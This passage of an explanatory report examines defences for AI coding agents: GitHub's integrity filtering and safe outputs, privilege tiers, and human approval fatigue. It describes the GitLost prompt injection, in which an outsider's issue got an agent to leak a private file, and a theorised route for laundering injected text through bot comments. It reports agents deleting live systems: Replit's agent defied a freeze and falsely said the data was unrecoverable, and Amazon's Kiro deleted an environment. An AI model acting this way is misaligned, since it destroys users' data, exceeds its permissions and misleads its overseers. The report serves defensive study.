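| approved | All of the above, plus content from owners, members, collaborators and recognised bots, pull requests from branches inside a public repository, and everything in private repositories |
| unapproved | All of the above, plus content from past contributors and first-time contributors |
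| none | Everything except content from accounts the project has blocked |

The name "none" means that the project sets no minimum, so it is the loosest setting.

If the workflow's author hasn't chosen a level, GitHub applies the approved level in public repositories and no filter in private and internal ones.

The filtering happens in a gateway, a separate program between the agent and GitHub. When the agent requests a list of open issues, for example, the gateway works out the level of each issue. It removes the issues below the minimum, passes the rest to the agent and logs each removal. The removed text can't mislead the agent because the agent never receives it.

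GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by the GitHub group that developed the tool, explains the rule in terms of sets. Each item carries tags that show how far the project trusts it, and the agent can read the item only if it has every tag that the workflow requires:

required tags ⊆ the item's tags

A workflow at the approved level requires the tags "none", "unapproved" and "approved". An issue from a past contributor has only the tags "none" and "unapproved", so the gateway removes it.

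This comparison doesn't depend on the wording of the issue. GitHub Next argues that filters that look for suspicious wording must be revised endlessly, because attackers rephrase their instructions or split them across several fields. Maintainers then have to tighten the filter until it also removes a lot of harmless text. A filter based on authorship doesn't need these revisions, but it removes outsiders' careful bug reports along with their attacks.

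GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter, like other identity checks, fails if someone steals a maintainer's account. A harmful file that a maintainer merges by mistake gets the highest trust level. The filter covers only content from GitHub, so it can't rank a web page or a ticket from another system. GitHub Next plans to extend it to other sources.

### Exceptions for particular people and items

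A single minimum level doesn't suit many projects, so GitHub also lets them list trusted users, whose content counts as approved, and blocked users, whose content is meant to be hidden from the agent. However, the filter for steps that run before the agent starts doesn't apply these lists, so such a step could still fetch text from a blocked user and leave it where the agent will find it.

Projects can also choose an approval label. When somebody adds it to an outsider's issue, the issue counts as approved, and the agent can read it. This lets a maintainer admit one useful report without trusting everything its author writes. It also makes the person adding the label responsible for recognising an attack.

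GitHub describes the label as a signal from a trusted reviewer, but its published rules check only that the item has the label. Like other label guards, it fails if an outsider can get the label applied without a review. GitHub's reference page doesn't describe any step that withdraws the approval if the author edits the issue afterwards. A project that uses approval labels would do well to check the text again just before the agent runs.

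An optional feature lets maintainers approve items with emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises an issue or comment to the approved level, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to "none". This is quick, but people already use these reactions for other purposes. A collaborator who gives a bug report a thumbs-up to say "I have this problem too" would also approve its text for the agent, possibly without reading it closely.

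### Safe outputs

The content filter limits what can influence the agent. If something misleads the agent anyway, a system GitHub calls safe outputs limits what it can do.

The agent has read-only access to the repository, so it can't add a label or open a pull request itself. Instead it writes a structured request, such as "add the label 'crash' to issue 214". According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a separate job with the necessary permission then carries out the request. In Agentic Workflows, a person approves the kinds of operation in advance and fixed rules decide on each request, whereas in the research system SUDP the user approves each operation.

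The checks begin after the agent has finished. They reject any operation that the workflow's author did not list, and they enforce the author's limit on the number of operations, such as three pull requests per run. They also remove secrets and unwanted material, such as web links, from the content. Because the checks are fixed program rules and not another language model, an attacker can't get an exception by writing persuasive text.

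InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover write permissions a developer grants directly or custom jobs they add to the workflow. A developer who finds the request system inconvenient can use either to bypass it, and the workflow will still be called a GitHub Agentic Workflow. A reviewer therefore has to check the permissions in each file.

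### One bug report under strict and relaxed settings

Suppose Leo reports that a public project's program crashes when a file name contains a space, and he has never contributed to the project. The project has two agent workflows. The sorting workflow may add labels and post one comment, and the fixing workflow may only open pull requests. GitHub's *Example* recommends this division between an agent that sorts incoming issues and agents that change code.

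With GitHub's default settings, Leo's issue starts neither workflow because he doesn't have write access. If a maintainer later starts the sorting workflow, the gateway removes Leo's issue before the agent can read it. Nothing Leo writes can mislead either agent, but a maintainer has to sort his report by hand.

The agent's other work can suffer too, because it has no indication that anything is missing. If the maintainer asks for a summary of open crash reports, the summary will omit Leo's and may still look complete. If a collaborator later reports the same crash, the agent can't point out that Leo already described how to reproduce it.

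GitHub saw this loss of service in its own repository for Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) counts 439 removals by the gateway there on 31 March and 1 April, 72% of them from two sorting workflows. The agents kept trying to process issues from the community that they weren't allowed to read. Two issues came up in nearly every run of some workflows, so the removals affected far fewer than 439 issues. In a similar report from 19 March, GitHub had already asked whether sorting agents should be able to read issues from unapproved contributors.

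To get Leo's report sorted, the project can let anyone start the sorting workflow and lower its minimum level to unapproved. The fixing workflow keeps the default settings. GitHub recommends these levels for the two kinds of work, but its guidance is inconsistent about first-time contributors like Leo. The reference table puts them in the unapproved level, while the advice below it is to use that level to exclude "first-time interactions".

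Many reporters would not pass even at the unapproved level, because GitHub places users with no connection to the repository under "none". In the April report, only 22% of the removals involved content tagged "unapproved". If the rest had only the "none" tag, about four in five removals would also have happened at the unapproved level.

A project that wants every outsider's report sorted therefore has to choose "none". But GitHub recommends that level for tasks such as spam detection and advises against applying the results without review. If the project follows this advice, the agent can suggest a label for Leo's report, but a maintainer still has to review and apply it. This is less work than sorting the report from scratch.

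| | Default settings | Sorting open to everyone | Sorting open, and a maintainer approves Leo's issue for fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo's issue starts the sorting workflow | no | yes | yes |
| Sorting agent reads Leo's text | no | yes | yes |
| Fixing agent reads Leo's text | no | no | yes |
| Main work left to maintainers | sorting every outsider's report | checking labels and comments | checking the issue, then reviewing the proposed fix |
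| Harm a hostile issue could do through permitted outputs | none | a wrong label or a misleading comment | also a harmful pull request |

The middle column assumes that the minimum level is low enough to admit Leo. In the last column, the maintainer has added the approval label, so when someone with write access starts the fixing workflow, the agent can use Leo's description to write a fix. The fix is only a pull request, which a person can reject.

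Opening the sorting workflow also means the project may have to pay for unwanted runs. GitHub lets projects limit how many times a workflow can run within a set period. This caps the bill, but an attacker who uses up the allowance could delay the sorting of Leo's report.

### Permitted outputs that mislead

Now suppose Leo's issue is an attack that misleads the sorting agent. The agent can't push code or reveal a secret it doesn't have, but it can request the wrong label. If a report of a serious security flaw is labelled "duplicate", maintainers may not look at it for weeks. The safe-output checks would pass the request because adding a label is permitted and the checks can't determine whether the label is correct.

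A misleading comment could do more harm. The agent might recommend a workaround that damages users' files, and users would have reason to trust advice from the project's own automation. Removing web links would block some of these comments, but not bad advice that contains no links. The project could reduce this risk by dropping comments from the permitted outputs and letting the agent choose only from a short list of labels. Leo would then get no automatic reply, but his report would still be sorted.

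If the project uses a label to mark approval, an agent that can add that label could approve the outsider's text for the fixing agent without any maintainer having looked at it. The project should therefore exclude the approval label from those that any agent can apply.

The outsider's instructions might also get past the fixing workflow's filter in a comment. GitHub treats content from recognised bots as approved, and these include "github-actions", the account workflows normally post under. If the sorting agent repeated Leo's instructions in a comment, the gateway could admit the comment even though it would remove Leo's issue. GitHub's filtering documentation doesn't describe a rule that lowers a bot's comment to the trust level of the text the bot read. This risk follows from the documented rules and is not a known attack. A project can avoid it by preventing agents that read outsiders'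 text from posting comments that other agents will read.

### The GitLost test

GitLost appears to be the only published outside test of Agentic Workflows. Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, disclosed it in July 2026. The test showed how a permitted comment can leak private information.

According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the tested workflow started when an issue was assigned. The agent could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and could post a comment. An outsider opened an issue asking for the contents of a file in a private repository. When GitHub automation assigned the issue, the agent started and posted the file in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this behaviour, but a small change in the issue's wording got past them.

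Safe outputs did not prevent the leak, because the workflow was supposed to produce a comment. As far as the reports show, the private file also contained no credential that a search for secrets would recognise. Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, points out in *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos* that the workflow had all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". The agent had permissions for many repositories, while its input came from a public one.

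Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak mainly to a workflow with too many permissions rather than to a lack of defences. This is fair, because somebody must have given the workflow access beyond its own repository. But GitHub's defaults don't help much once that has happened. The setting that limits which repositories the agent can read defaults to "all", which means every repository the token can reach. Limiting the agent to the public repository would have kept the private file out of reach, however the attacker worded the issue.

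GitLost is weaker evidence about the content filter because news reports describe the workflow's trigger and permissions but not its minimum level. If the public default was in force and the issue came from an account with no connection to the repository, the filter should have removed the issue, and the test revealed a failure. If Noma had lowered the level so that the agent could answer outsiders, the filter worked as configured.

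GitHub Next says the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories. The theory behind the filter, decentralised information flow control, has a rule against such leaks. An agent that has read a private repository carries a secrecy tag for it and can write only to places with the same tag. A public comment has no such tag, so the system would refuse to post it. When GitHub Next described the filter, the system recorded these tags but did not yet enforce the rule.

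Noma recommends giving agents only the access they need and restricting what they can post publicly, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). Noma also proposed that GitHub's documentation warn about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added the warning. Callahan's *GitLost* (2026) reports that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but does not quote the new text.

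Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how often the content filter or safe outputs stop attacks. The *GitInject* results don't apply here because that author filter kept the agent from starting, whereas Agentic Workflows can start the agent and remove only some of the text. A useful test would run the same attacks at each of the four levels and count the successful attacks and the genuine bug reports that never reach the agent.

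## Privilege tiers between test and live systems: Replit, Amazon and critical infrastructure

GitLost began with an outsider's issue, but agents have also damaged live systems without an outsider's involvement. At Replit in July 2025 and, according to press reports, at Amazon in December 2025, authorised people gave an agent ordinary work and it deleted part of a live system. A trigger restriction would still have let these people start the agent, and a content filter would have had no outsider's text to remove. A privilege tier, a level of authority that determines which actions run freely, which need approval and which the system refuses, could have helped.

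### Actions and environments

Software teams usually keep several copies of a system. They try changes in a development environment, test them in staging, which imitates the live system, and then release them to production, which customers use. A command that deletes a database may take a developer an afternoon to fix in development but can destroy a company's records in production. Useful privilege tiers therefore depend on both the action and the environment.

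*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a grid of this kind for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The design puts the checks outside the model in case an attacker already controls the agent.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Propose (a pull request or trial run) | automatic | automatic | automatic, but a person reviews and merges the pull request |
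| Change | automatic | notify | approval |
| Delete | approval | approval | refused |

"Notify" presumably means the action goes ahead and someone receives a message about it. Proposals are automatic even in production because they have no effect until a person accepts them.

Suppose an agent looking for ways to cut costs finds a program called "old-reports" that seems to do nothing, and tries to delete it. In the development environment, the request goes to a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway holds the request and shows a reviewer who made it, the reason, the exact command and a preview of the result. If the reviewer approves, the approval covers only that command and soon expires. The gateway enforces this with a hash, a short string calculated from the command and its details. If the agent then tries to delete "reports" instead, the hash no longer matches and the approval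 doesn't apply. OWASP's advice that an approving comment should name the exact version of the code has the same purpose.

In staging, the request follows the same path. In production, the system blocks it, and no approver can release it. The agent can still open a pull request that removes "old-reports" from the files describing the production system. If a person merges it, a deployment tool deletes the program. The grid therefore moves the decision to a code review, which leaves a history and makes the change easier to reverse. A reviewer who doesn't know that a customer downloads those reports every quarter could still approve the deletion.

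An agent can also cut customers off from a service without deleting it. Kubernetes can run several copies of a program, and an agent could set the number of copies to zero, which counts as a change rather than a deletion. Podala Narasimha's sample rules therefore check the number in the request as well as the type of action, and refuse zero.

The sample rules don't fully match the grid. One stops agents from deleting programs in any environment, although the grid allows this with approval in development and staging. Another allows restarts in production after approval but doesn't cover restarts in development, so the system would refuse those by default, although the grid makes them automatic. A team that copied the samples would therefore get a stricter policy than the one in the grid. Podala Narasimha describes the samples as illustrative, reports no measurements, and lists inconsistent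 policies among the remaining risks.

The grid also works only if the environments are separate and the system can tell them apart. The sample approval rule identifies production systems by names that begin with "prod-", so a live system with another name could fall under the wrong rules. If development and production share a database, deleting data in development also deletes it in production.

### The Replit deletion

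Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs apps from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using it to build an app. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

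Lemkin was an authorised user working on his own project. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent later wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The agent also wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin then restored it himself.

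The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so it depended on the model taking the warnings into account at every later step. The agent's database connection still had permission to delete records. The database could check that permission but had no information about the freeze, so it carried out the command.

With an access control, a program outside the model checks each request and can refuse it whatever the model decides. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have needed to let Lemkin revoke the agent's write access or switch it to a read-only connection. Podala Narasimha's principle is that "the model is not a security boundary". Wang and colleagues' survey applied the same idea by not counting a warning in a prompt as a guard.

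An instruction can still make a harmful action less likely. But SaaStr says the agent had already been changing code during the freeze, a sign that the warnings weren't working. It also says Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze, and that Lemkin's team had not realised the preview and the live app used the same database.

### Separate databases

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production. He also promised better ways to restore data and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the separation was initially a beta release.

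The agent can now edit the development database but not the production one, according to Replit's documentation. It reads live data through a replica, an up-to-date copy that it can't change. If an agent repeated the July deletion under these rules, it would destroy test data but not live records. SaaStr agrees that the separation would have prevented its loss.

A deletion can still reach production when the user publishes a new version of the app, because Replit then applies changes in the structure of the development database to the live one. For example, if the agent removed a column of phone numbers in development, publishing would remove every customer's phone number from the live database. Replit warns about changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a converted copy, and waits for the user's approval. If a column has been renamed, the user has to confirm that it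 is a rename, or Replit will drop the old data.

Separating the test and live systems stops the agent from directly deleting live data and leaves the remaining risk with the user who approves the update. Many of Replit's customers use it because they are not programmers, so they may struggle to judge a warning about database structure.

Some apps also use an outside database and store its connection details among the project's secrets. Replit says the agent can check those secrets, and its promise about production covers the database that Replit manages. A user with an outside database should probably give the agent a read-only connection or one to a test copy. The replica doesn't protect privacy either, since a misled agent could still read and disclose customers' data.

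Replit took longer to separate the databases of older apps. When a user copied an app under Replit's previous system, the copy stayed connected to the original's database, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, more than ten months after Lemkin's loss.

SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze. Separating the databases doesn't enforce one either, because the agent can still change the app's code while the live data stays safe. If a harmful change gets through, Replit's *Data recovery* says users can restore the production database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on the Core plan. With this documentation, users no longer have to rely on the agent to find out whether recovery is possible.

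### Amazon's December disruption

On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had contributed to a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

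Amazon confirmed that a disruption occurred in December but published a rebuttal to much of the report. The two accounts differ on several points.

| Point | Financial Times report | Amazon's response |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "brief", with no figure |
| What failed | a system that customers used | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | a person had set up an access role wrongly |
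| Other incidents | a second disruption involving AI tools | no second event affected AWS |

An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company also said it received no customer inquiries about the December disruption, which affected a region in mainland China, and that its main computing and storage services kept working.

Amazon's explanation and the Financial Times report conflict less about the cause than the public argument suggests. Kiro chose to delete the environment, and excessive permissions allowed it to do so. Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. A person with the same role could have typed the same command, but that doesn't mean the engineer would have.

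According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. To check that claim, outsiders would need Amazon's incident records and figures for how much work was done with and without AI.

In the Financial Times text *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would have. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

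Amazon's statement doesn't say whether Kiro requested approval before deleting the environment. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention. Any request would presumably have gone to the engineer using Kiro, so one person could have both started and approved the deletion.

A role without permission to delete would have prevented the disruption no matter who gave the command, so the role matters more to the design of access rules than the argument over blame. Under the Kubernetes grid, the system would have refused the deletion because it was in production.

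Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access. It didn't specify in its statement whether a colleague reviews every change or only the decision to grant access. The difference is large with an agent, because a colleague who approves two hours of access might see none of the 200 commands the agent runs in that time. Requiring approval for each exact command would give much more control but would produce 200 requests.

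### Approval by senior engineers

In March 2026, problems on Amazon's retail website, which is separate from AWS, led to reports of another approval rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure, devoted a 10 March meeting to the outages.

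According to Fortune's (2026) account of the Financial Times report, Treadwell planned to require more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described the rule as already in force.

Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

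Internal documents described in the press complicate Amazon's account. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the website. This evidence suggests that managers were worried about AI-assisted changes, but it doesn't establish that the seniority rule took effect.

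Business Insider reported a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset". NDTV says it covered 335 systems that directly affect shoppers and required two reviews and written documentation before a change went live. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes it as temporary. As reported, the reset applied to particular systems rather than to AI-assisted work specifically, so it would not contradict Amazon's denial.

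The best argument for requiring a senior engineer's approval is that they may know a wiki page is out of date when a newer colleague doesn't. But the reported rule can apply only if someone knows that AI helped. In the incident Amazon describes, the tool gave advice and a person acted on it, so the change might have looked like ordinary human work. The rule also names only junior and mid-level engineers, so it doesn't cover senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes.

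A rule based on the system being changed avoids both gaps. Every change to the payment system would get two reviews, whoever wrote it and whatever tools they used. However, many harmless changes would also have to wait for review.

Requiring senior engineers to approve changes also concentrates the review work on a few people. If a team has three senior engineers and twelve other members who each make five AI-assisted changes a week, the senior engineers have 60 changes to review. At 20 minutes per review, that takes 20 hours a week, or nearly seven hours for each senior engineer. If AI tools doubled the number of changes, each would spend more than 13 hours a week on reviews. They would have to delay changes or review them less carefully.

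### Combined identity

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, July 2026) describes a stricter arrangement. It covers AI agents that help run a major cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres, where one wrong setting on a network device could cut off a whole region.

Each request from an agent carries the identity of the person it is working for, the identity of the agent itself, and information about the current task. The system allows only what all three permit:

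effective access = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ limits of the task

For example, an engineer might be allowed to read and change devices in three data centres, while the agent may only read devices. If the task concerns a fault in one data centre, the agent can read devices there but can't change them or look at the other two. At Amazon, by contrast, the tools reportedly received all of the operator's permissions, so any mistake in the engineer's role also applied to the agent.

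Combined identity also reduces Hardy's confused deputy problem. A person who lacks access to a device can't get it by asking a more powerful agent, because the person's own permissions limit what the agent can do for them.

The arrangement is awkward for automatic triggers because, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge, the person must have an active session, and they may not have one when an alert fires at 3 a.m. A company could use the on-call engineer's identity, but that engineer might know nothing about the run. GitHub's automations have a similar weakness, since GitHub attributes each run to the automation's creator.

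### Checks on individual values

The system then checks the request at five levels, and any of them can refuse it.

| Level | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Platform | The person must belong to a particular security group |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the tool that reaches devices |
| Function | It may read a device's details but not update its settings |
| Parameter | It may not name an environment that begins with "prod-" |
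| Current task | It may act only during an active incident, on at most ten devices |

A parameter is a value that the agent supplies with its request, such as the name of a device. Malik and colleagues found that most refusals happened at the parameter level. They argue that parameter checks matter even for read requests, because an agent that can look up any device could list the company's entire network.

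The parameter rules compare text with patterns, which limits what they can express. They can miss a live system with an unexpected name, as Podala Narasimha's sample rule can. The teams that own each tool write its rules, and Malik and colleagues note that this assumes those teams know enough about security to write them correctly.

### Rising levels of approval

Riskier operations need stronger approval, and the agent's role shrinks as the risk rises.

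| Approval level | How long it lasts | Purpose | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no time limit | reading and diagnosis | act directly |
| Temporary elevation | up to 8 hours | changing settings | act only through a playbook |
| Multi-party approval | one operation | changing production | not start the process |

A playbook is a fixed series of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. If an agent concludes that a device needs a restart, it can pass the job to a restart playbook, which has permission to make the change. The agent can't invent a dangerous command this way, but it could still recommend the wrong playbook or name the wrong device.

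The agents can write to monitoring systems and some corporate and software development tools, but the system denies them changes to the core platform and network devices. Malik and colleagues don't say whether those development tools include the repository that stores the access rules. Merged rule changes take effect in less than 30 seconds, so a lot depends on the reviewer who must approve them.

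Malik and colleagues also bar agents from starting a multi-party approval, arguing that unpredictable actors should never authorise their own high-risk operations. But an agent that starts an approval is only requesting the operation, and people would still decide whether to allow it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can request a production change, which the gateway holds for approval.

The ban is easier to defend as a limit on what reaches the approvers. A person has to turn the agent's recommendation into a request before the approvers see it, so a faulty agent can't flood them with requests or keep resubmitting one they refused. This extra step slows the response to an outage, and it adds little protection if the person simply copies the agent's recommendation into the request.

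### Results from eight months of use

Malik and colleagues report eight months of production use with more than 20 agents, more than 60 playbooks and 123 human users. They report no unauthorised writes and say the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to exceed permissions. Some of these attempts may have been innocent, because the researchers say agents often try to use tools they wrongly assume they have.

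The figures are evidence that the checks were in use and refused requests, but much weaker evidence that the system prevented outages. The count of unauthorised writes leaves out harmful changes that the rules allowed. If Amazon's account of December is right, the engineer's role permitted the deletion, so an organisation could have suffered that disruption and still reported no unauthorised writes. The 47 attempts also exclude any that the system did not detect.

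Malik and colleagues say refusals became less common over time as agents learned their limits. Another possible explanation is that teams changed the rules to permit requests that the system had been refusing. In the fourth month, the company let the teams that own the tools manage their own rules, and the typical time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. The paper doesn't separate the two explanations.

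Some of the paper's figures on scale are hard to reconcile. The abstract refers to thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks, but the results list 450 agent operations a day and only 1,474 playbook runs in the whole measurement period. The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. If that rate applies to the 450 agent operations, the system wrongly refuses between one and two a day, which is a minor problem unless one of them is an urgent repair.

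The paper doesn't compare the number or severity of outages before and after the controls, or between teams with and without them. Such a comparison would also have to adjust for workload, since a team that gives its agents fewer tasks will have fewer accidents. Podala Narasimha proposes a more direct test, in which engineers switch off the upper layers of protection one at a time and check whether the next layer stops the harmful action by itself. Narasimha also proposes measuring how many approvals each incident requires and how long people take to give them, but leaves both experiments to future work.

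## Human approval under load: permission prompts and code review

A privilege tier can hold a risky action until someone approves it, and a branch rule can hold a pull request until someone reviews it. Both controls leave the remaining risk to human judgment, so they depend on how well people decide when many requests arrive.

### Approving an action and reviewing finished work

A permission prompt appears before an agent takes an action, such as running a command, and the agent must wait for an answer. Code review happens after the agent has finished, when a person reads the changes before merging them.

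| | Permission prompt | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver sees | one command, or a short description of one action | the changed lines, a description and often test results |
| Time it takes | seconds | minutes or longer, often after hours of waiting |
| Errors the approver can catch | deleting the wrong data, reading a secret, contacting an outside site | bugs, security flaws and unnecessary changes |
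| Errors that stay hidden | flaws in the finished code, and effects buried inside a script | actions that leave no trace in the code |

Suppose an agent fixing a crash copies the project's passwords to an outside site and then writes a correct fix. The pull request contains only the fix, so even a careful reviewer would accept it. Only someone who saw the copying command before it ran could have stopped the leak. If the agent instead writes a fix with a security flaw, the reviewer is more likely to catch it than the person approving permission prompts, because a prompt asking to edit one file doesn't reveal the flaw.

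Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions carefully before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of developers who often approved actions without a close look was highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%) and lowest for accessing secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

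Developers who gave their agents more freedom looked less closely at requests and used no more safeguards than others. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

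These answers are self-reports from volunteers. The researchers also discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, most of them because people had finished the survey implausibly fast.

### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The company doesn't explain the difference, so the two figures are weak evidence of a rise.

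A high approval rate can mean that the requests were safe, that people weren't reading them, or both. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. Mia reads every request and refuses the ten dangerous ones and 20 others she finds unnecessary. Tom reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but Mia stops every dangerous action and Tom probably stops none.

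Anthropic suspects that many users are closer to Tom. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its requests to act, which shows that they object when they engage with a question. But people have more reasons to reject a plan, which can be disappointing without being dangerous. The comparison would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how many of the approved requests were harmful.

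The approval rate also leaves out every action that users have told Claude Code to perform without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, describing an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users auto-approve all actions in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share passes 40% by the time a user has completed 750 sessions.

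Growing trust is one explanation for the increase. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, gives another. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to choose the setting they had wanted from the start.

Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, which suggests that some of them replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in. This can correct a long task that is drifting off course, but a deletion that takes less than a second is over before anyone can interrupt it.

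Other users have removed prompts a few at a time. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Planted requests

An experimenter can test whether people approve requests because the requests are safe or because they aren't paying attention by planting a request they should refuse and counting how many refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic approver, a language model that classifies each action as safe or dangerous, blocked 89%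 of the same commands.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This difference is consistent with approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention because they answer so many requests. However, each tester met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the beginning.

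Anthropic published the study while announcing that automatic approval would become the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Even if developers working on their own projects caught such commands at three times the rate, they would still miss more than half of them.

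People did much better in an experiment without a coding task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. The assistant attempted 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. Each participant used one of three designs.

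| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who were asked to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. They allowed roughly 73% of all requests, far below the rates for Claude Code, probably in part because many more of the requests warranted refusal. This supports the view that an approval rate of 93% or 97% is high partly because most of the requests are safe.

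Overreach is less serious than danger, and some participants may have wanted the extra help. Of those who approved every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that named the amount, the recipient or the data, whereas coding agents usually show a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information to judge. For example, a command to run a set-up script looked routine, but approving it allowed whatever the script contained.

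Yan's participants also had no other work to do, whereas Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task, as developers usually are when a prompt appears.

### When the number of changes doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-term evidence on code review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

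| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

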